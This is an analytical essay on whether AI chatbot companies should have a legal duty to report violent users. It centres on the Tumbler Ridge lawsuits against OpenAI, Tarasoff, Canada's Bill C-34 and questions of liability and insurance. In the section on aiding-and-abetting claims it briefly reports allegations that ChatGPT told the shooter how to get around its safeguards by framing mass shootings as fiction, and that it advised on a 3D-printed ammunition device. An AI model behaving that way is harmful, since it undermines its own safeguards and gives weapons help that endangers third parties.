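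Staffing would be affordable in this example. At ten minutes a case, a million reviews would occupy about 80 full-time employees for a year. Accuracy would be harder to achieve, because the reviewers read the same fragments as the software. If they could clear 99.9 percent of the false positives, nearly half of the reports would be correct, but Diab's argument gives reason to doubt that they could. In practice, a "tiny group" at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

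OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, far fewer than the roughly 10,900 in the example. The company may be referring only the clearest cases, or it may start with fewer flags. The total does not show how many referrals were wrong or how many dangerous users the company missed.

A Florida case shows what a referral can lead to. A 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and described waiting for her in a parking lot. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). A court gave him eight years of probation.

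The other case is less clear. Brazilian authorities held a 36-year-old farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, investigators received even less context than OpenAI had.

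### What users stop saying

A reporting duty could also backfire if it stopped people from talking about violent thoughts to anyone who might help. The best evidence comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states that had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, controlling for lasting differences between states. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5 percent, and suggested that some patients had gone without treatment because therapists could no longer promise confidentiality.

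Edwards's result is troubling for anyone who wants to extend *Tarasoff*, but it applies only partly to chatbots. Edwards had data on laws and deaths, but not on what patients told their therapists. States also chose when to legislate, so something else that changed around the same time could explain part of the increase. The mechanism also depends on therapy preventing violence. Losing conversations with a chatbot would not raise the homicide rate if they do nothing to calm a dangerous person. If they sometimes do, as OpenAI hopes when it trains ChatGPT to de-escalate, losing them could cause the same harm.

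Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency surveillance became public. Views fell by roughly 20 percent, and the trend changed from rising to falling. This is good evidence that people avoid lawful reading when they fear being watched. But Penney measured a reaction to heavily publicized government surveillance, and people may react less to a company's safety policy. They may also react more, because a conversation about one's own anger is far more revealing than a visit to an encyclopedia.

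Many chatbot users may not yet know the privacy risks they face. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting disclosures to a therapist also covered their chats. Participants tended to guard financial or location data more carefully than emotional disclosures. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, but the study suggests that current habits are a poor guide to what users would withhold if a reporting duty became widely known.

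The same caution applies to ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February, six months after the company disclosed that it might report people to the police. Evidently users had not left in large numbers, but the count does not show which subjects they avoid discussing with ChatGPT.

### Lior's narrow duty

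Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, answered the surveillance objection in April 2026 by arguing that a duty limited to flagged material would not require new monitoring, because most AI companies already use automated systems to flag dangerous conversations. Lior also argues that users have weaker claims to confidentiality than therapy patients, which makes disclosure easier to justify. On this view, Tumbler Ridge is a relatively easy case because software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it.

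The point about existing surveillance is largely correct, and OpenAI's staff also read chats for reasons other than safety. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading users' prompts, including some with sensitive personal information, to improve the company's models. A company that does this cannot reasonably object that a safety review would be the first intrusion. But a user loses much more when a reader can send the police to their home than when the reader is grading a chatbot's answers.

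Lior's argument about confidentiality is less convincing. Kwesi's interviews show that weak legal protection does not mean people expect little privacy. A therapist's duty of confidentiality also discourages needless warnings, which break a professional obligation and may lose the therapist a patient. A chatbot company has much less to lose from reporting a harmless user, so it would report too often if the law punished it only for failing to report.

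Lior illustrates the new duty with *Gavalas v. Google*, filed on March 4, 2026. A father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son, Jonathan Gavalas, into a romantic relationship and encouraged him to take his own life. According to the complaint, Jonathan's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, yet Google never restricted or suspended it, even after he uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying.

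If these allegations are true, Google had plenty of warning, though Lior's account of the complaint mentions flags but no human reviewer. A duty that began with an automated flag would cover Gavalas, along with the million harmless users in the illustration. A duty that began only after human review might not cover him, and Google could limit its liability by assigning fewer reviewers.

The surveillance objection has much less force against protective steps that stay between the company and the user, such as restricting the account or changing how the chatbot responds. Pausing an account by mistake annoys the user, but the company can reverse it, while a mistaken police visit may do lasting damage.

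### The incentive to stop looking

A duty based only on what a company actually knows protects privacy better than a broader one, but it gives the company a reason to know less. Lior concedes that this incentive exists and expects courts to reject willful blindness, given the clear evidence of serious harm. Yet a court can do that only by holding the company responsible for what it should have found. This brings back Volokh's problem, since the safest way to avoid liability is then to search everything.

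In the United States, lawmakers cannot easily solve this problem by ordering companies to keep scanning, because the order could turn the scans into government searches. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but generally does not restrict a private company searching its own systems. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required some and encouraged others, although it upheld the tests as reasonable.

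Courts would apply the same analysis to a statute compelling OpenAI to scan every conversation for violence. If judges found the scans unreasonable, they could exclude the conversations from a criminal trial, making a dangerous user harder to convict. An ordinary negligence duty is less like compulsion because it does not require any particular search. But a court might still treat it as compulsion if the threat of damages left companies no realistic choice but to scan.

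Congress dealt with a similar problem in the law on child sexual abuse material. Online providers must report such material once they know about it, but the statute expressly does not require them to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, and it sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. So a duty triggered by knowledge does not always make companies stop searching.

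The comparison with scanning for known illegal images is encouraging but imperfect. Software can match those images with few errors, and possessing them is a crime whatever the user intends. A company that stopped scanning would also badly damage its reputation. The same violent words, however, may appear in a plan or a short story, and every review creates another judgment for which someone could sue.

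### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government is trying to settle the matter with Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, which would require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly, as Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*. The bill provides for crisis intervention protocols covering self-harm, suicide and violence for users who are in danger or threatening others, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). "Crisis intervention" can mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police, so the effect on privacy depends on the threshold for intervening and on who receives the information. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, similarly said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how its details were worked out.

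A new Digital Safety Commission would review companies' safety plans and could fine them millions of dollars. The bill is not yet law. On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberal government has a majority, so its minister will largely decide which amendments pass.

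The Fourth Amendment does not apply in Canada, but section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people against unreasonable searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October on the bill's constitutional implications, lists that right and freedom of expression among those the bill may affect. The government can lawfully limit these rights if it can justify doing so.

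A statute can answer part of the surveillance objection better than a judge-made duty can. Under negligence law, a company learns whether it reported enough only after someone has died and a jury has heard the case. A legislature can define the reporting threshold beforehand, require the statistics Geist wants, and protect companies that make a reasonable decision, whether or not they report. California did something similar for therapists. As Lior explains, a 1985 statute codified the *Tarasoff* duty, and therapists can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police.

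Legislation could also send reports to trained threat assessors before the police see them. Canada already sends reports of suspicious bank transactions to a financial intelligence agency first. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still rely on companies scanning millions of private conversations. A statute does not remove that difficulty, and heavy fines could encourage over-reporting just as damages would. But a statute would let elected legislators decide openly how much scanning to accept, and change the threshold if published numbers showed too many false alarms.

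## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and the burden of liability, April to December 2026

While Canada's Parliament considers Bill C-34, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are asking a federal court in San Francisco to find that OpenAI already had a duty to call the police. Families of seven people killed or injured sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On September 2, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia's government also sued on September 21. OpenAI therefore faces at least 38 suits in San Francisco over its handling of one user.

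### The failure to call the police

The main negligence claim follows *Tarasoff* closely, with OpenAI in place of the therapist and its automated flag for "gun violence activity and planning" in place of the diagnosis. The complaints allege that the company's investigations team decided that Van Rootselaar's conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that executives overruled the team. If so, the case would satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrower version of the duty.

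OpenAI disputes this account, and O'Leary's February letter described the review differently. The September complaints allege that the veto came from the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations had influenced it. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so OpenAI cannot win at this stage by contradicting them.

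*Tarasoff* still doesn't match these cases well. Poddar threatened one particular woman. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood and then did. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may therefore have to show that the June 2025 conversations identified particular people, or at least the school. They also fault OpenAI for not calling the police, whereas Tarasoff's parents complained that nobody had warned the family. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Making that call would be less of a burden on OpenAI than warning every possible victim, though the officers in *Tarasoff* got such a call and let Poddar go.

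The plaintiffs could use a theory of negligent undertaking to get around the special-relationship requirement. OpenAI chose to scan for violence, employed people to review what the software found, and banned the account, so a court could ask whether it did this protective work carefully. British Columbia's allegations fit that theory. The province says that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and claimed to protect minors and the public, but that its protections were "inadequate and unenforced."

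Under § 43 of the Restatement (Third), however, an outsider who shows carelessness in a voluntary task must also show that it increased the risk, that someone relied on the defendant to do the task, or that the defendant had taken over a duty somebody else owed the victim. By banning the account without reporting it, OpenAI probably left Tumbler Ridge no worse off than if it had never reviewed the account. Reliance is also difficult to show. The plaintiffs would need evidence that residents or the police took fewer precautions because of OpenAI's policy of reporting imminent threats, which it published in August 2025, two months after it had decided what to do about this account.

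The suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which requires knowing and substantial help but no special relationship. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack brought a federal claim of this kind against social media companies. The US Supreme Court rejected it, holding that the companies had not aided the attack merely by hosting the group's posts and failing to remove its members. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to rely on what ChatGPT itself wrote. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying "the chatbot is helping plan murders." *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device she had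 made.

### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. The shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, and the witnesses and records are there, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The argument is reasonable because whether a report would have prevented the shooting depends largely on what the RCMP would have done with it. A Canadian court is also available. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with a catastrophic brain injury, had filed a claim in the British Columbia Supreme Court by March, according to Fortune (2026), and she joined the San Francisco plaintiffs in April.

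British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to make a report. Her government's choice of a California court also undercuts OpenAI's claim that the province's interest in the tragedy requires a trial in British Columbia.

The cost could vary considerably depending on where the lawsuits are heard. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, which is now more than C$400,000 after adjusting for inflation. California has no comparable cap outside medical malpractice, although a judge there might apply British Columbia's law. Neither place caps compensation for future medical care, so a child with a severe brain injury could recover millions in either.

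In a motion unsealed in December, OpenAI denies that it owes the duty to warn that a psychotherapist owes when a patient threatens a particular person, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar's last months also helps it argue that it could not control her. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT had repeatedly steered her toward safety, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools, and that her use then fell by more than 90 percent. Patients can also leave a therapist, but switching chatbots takes only a few seconds.

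OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI made a similar defense in *Raine*. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had been suicidal for years before using it.

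These totals mainly bear on whether ChatGPT was defective or helped with the attack, and they are weak evidence even on those questions, because a single useful answer about a weapon could outweigh hundreds of refusals. The refusals might help the plaintiffs on the failure to report, since a long series of them suggests that OpenAI's software detected a problem. The number before the June 2025 ban would matter most, because the reviewers could not have considered later refusals.

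OpenAI's claim of ignorance is stronger in Florida. A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. In a September motion, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI employees had read the conversations. But ignorance of one user's plan may not be decisive under Florida law, because the duty in *Garcia* did not depend on knowing what any particular user would do.

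### The unsealing order

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chats secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already made many of the conversations public. She allowed only narrow redactions, including "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons. The order concerned access to the evidence and did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

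OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found the reference too vague. No person or institution in the province had asserted a privacy interest, although the request had been pending for more than a month. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it. The decision is a poor guide to how courts would treat a living user, who, unlike Van Rootselaar, could object.

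OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute that restricts when providers may disclose their users' communications. Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to IT之家, she also found that OpenAI had not shown that it lacked the power to consent to disclosure itself. She ruled only on OpenAI's arguments, so another company could still persuade a court that the Act covers chatbots.

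Even where the Act applies, it lets a provider alert the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, so it is unlikely to excuse a company that failed to report an imminent threat. If the Act does not apply, chatbot conversations lack a federal protection that email has, which strengthens the surveillance objection.

In September, two users also filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that it had misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This complaint is compatible with the demand that OpenAI report threats, since the company could tell users plainly who reads their conversations and still report a credible threat. Still, a company would understandably resent being sued both for reading chats and for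 not reporting threats in them.

### An auditor and a blackout

Judges have long worried about liability far out of proportion to a defendant's mistake. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent and supplied it with 32 copies to show banks and other creditors. Ultramares, a lender the accountants did not know about, relied on one and lost its money. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected the negligence claim because it threatened accountants with liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." He left them open to a claim for fraud.

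Cardozo's reasoning applies less naturally to a shooting, because a gunman can harm only the people he can reach, while any number of lenders can rely on one misleading balance sheet. *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) is a closer precedent because it concerned a physical injury. A failure at Consolidated Edison blacked out most of New York City in July 1977, and Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark stairs to his building's basement while going to get water. He had a contract with the utility for his apartment, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs.

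The same New York court dismissed Strauss's claim against Con Edison even though a jury in another case had already found the utility grossly negligent. The court limited the duty to people with a contract for the relevant electricity so that Con Edison would not face crushing liability. If a court drew the same line for OpenAI, only account holders could sue, which would exclude the children shot at Tumbler Ridge. Judge Bernard Meyer objected in dissent that Con Edison should have had to prove that liability would be ruinous. His objection applies even more strongly to OpenAI because it can set its own prices and refuse customers, which a regulated utility generally cannot do.

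Also, unlike a blackout, a failure to report one user does not injure people all over a city at once. A bad model update might injure many people at once, because the same flaw reaches every user. The fear of crushing liability is therefore a more convincing objection to design-defect claims than to a duty to report known threats.

### The cost of care and the price of insurance

California's courts are less receptive to this objection than New York's. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), companies argued that they should owe no duty to people exposed to asbestos on workers' clothes, partly because so many might sue. The California Supreme Court answered that the relevant burden under *Rowland* is the cost of taking care, not the cost of compensating people already injured. But it limited the duty to members of the workers' households, since otherwise anyone who had spent time near a worker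 might have sued.

On this approach, OpenAI cannot defeat a duty by pointing to the total damages it might owe the people of Tumbler Ridge alone. It would have to show that reviewing and reporting threats properly is too burdensome, which is hard to do because it already does both. The burden on the community is a better argument for OpenAI, because it includes mistaken police visits to harmless users.

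Insurance is a separate factor, and the evidence there supports the industry. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that insurers including AIG and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These developments suggest that insurers struggle to price the risk, but OpenAI may still be able to buy specialist coverage even if ordinary business policies exclude AI claims.

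The number of claims is growing. By NPR's count, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies before September 2 over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. The thirty new complaints filed that day nearly doubled the total. Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI in June, and the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company in October.

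If each of the 37 private Tumbler Ridge suits ended in an award of $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would owe $370 million, or about 41 cents for each of its more than 900 million weekly users. That would be a serious expense, but it would not threaten the survival of a company of OpenAI's size.

### How much a narrow duty would limit liability

A duty limited to threats that human reviewers had judged credible would cover few users. OpenAI would already have met it in the cases behind its roughly 200 referrals last quarter. The company could be liable only if it decided not to report a credible threat and someone was later hurt. Victims would still have to prove that the decision was unreasonable and that a report would probably have prevented the injury. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that lawsuits are the right way to regulate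 chatbots. He points out that the cause of an atrocity "is often not clear," according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). That uncertainty is a reason to be skeptical of these suits, but it also means that many similar claims would fail.

A company can spend a great deal defeating a claim, though, and hindsight makes the outcome hard to predict. Jurors would see the file that preceded a killing but none of the similar files that reviewers had rightly closed. The best evidence against OpenAI may be the alleged recommendation by its own staff, and other companies could respond by discouraging reviewers from putting such recommendations in writing. OpenAI could show jurors how often the same warning signs were not followed by violence, but it would have to disclose far more about its monitoring than it has.

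The losses also come in clusters, since a company might go years without missing a dangerous user and then face dozens of claims over one. OpenAI can probably pay those claims, but if the law gives victims no claim, they and their families bear the losses from a decision they had no part in. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that letting the company control safety decisions creates a moral hazard, and he favors mandatory reporting laws.

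An award that OpenAI could pay might bankrupt a start-up, and victims might then collect very little. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally never see users' conversations, so a duty triggered by human review would not apply to them. Their main legal risk is design claims over copies of a model that they can no longer update or switch off.

Some protective measures are cheap even for a small company, and locking an account costs almost nothing. In *Doe*, a California judge ordered OpenAI in April to keep the former boyfriend's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A lock will not stop a user who opens another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

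Legislators could also limit the damages. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped the liability of American nuclear operators for an accident, while ensuring that money is available to compensate victims. A similar scheme for chatbots could keep the damages from one shooting from ruining a small developer, although a low cap would weaken the incentive to take care.

Courts cannot set up a compensation fund, but they can limit who may sue, as the court did in *Kesner*. The San Francisco plaintiffs include a child with a brain injury, people who were in the school during the shooting, and a province that would put any proceeds toward supporting the town and building a new school. A duty to protect people from violence plainly covers the child. The province's financial losses are much closer to those of the lender in *Ultramares*, and a court could dismiss the province's claim without dismissing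 the child's.
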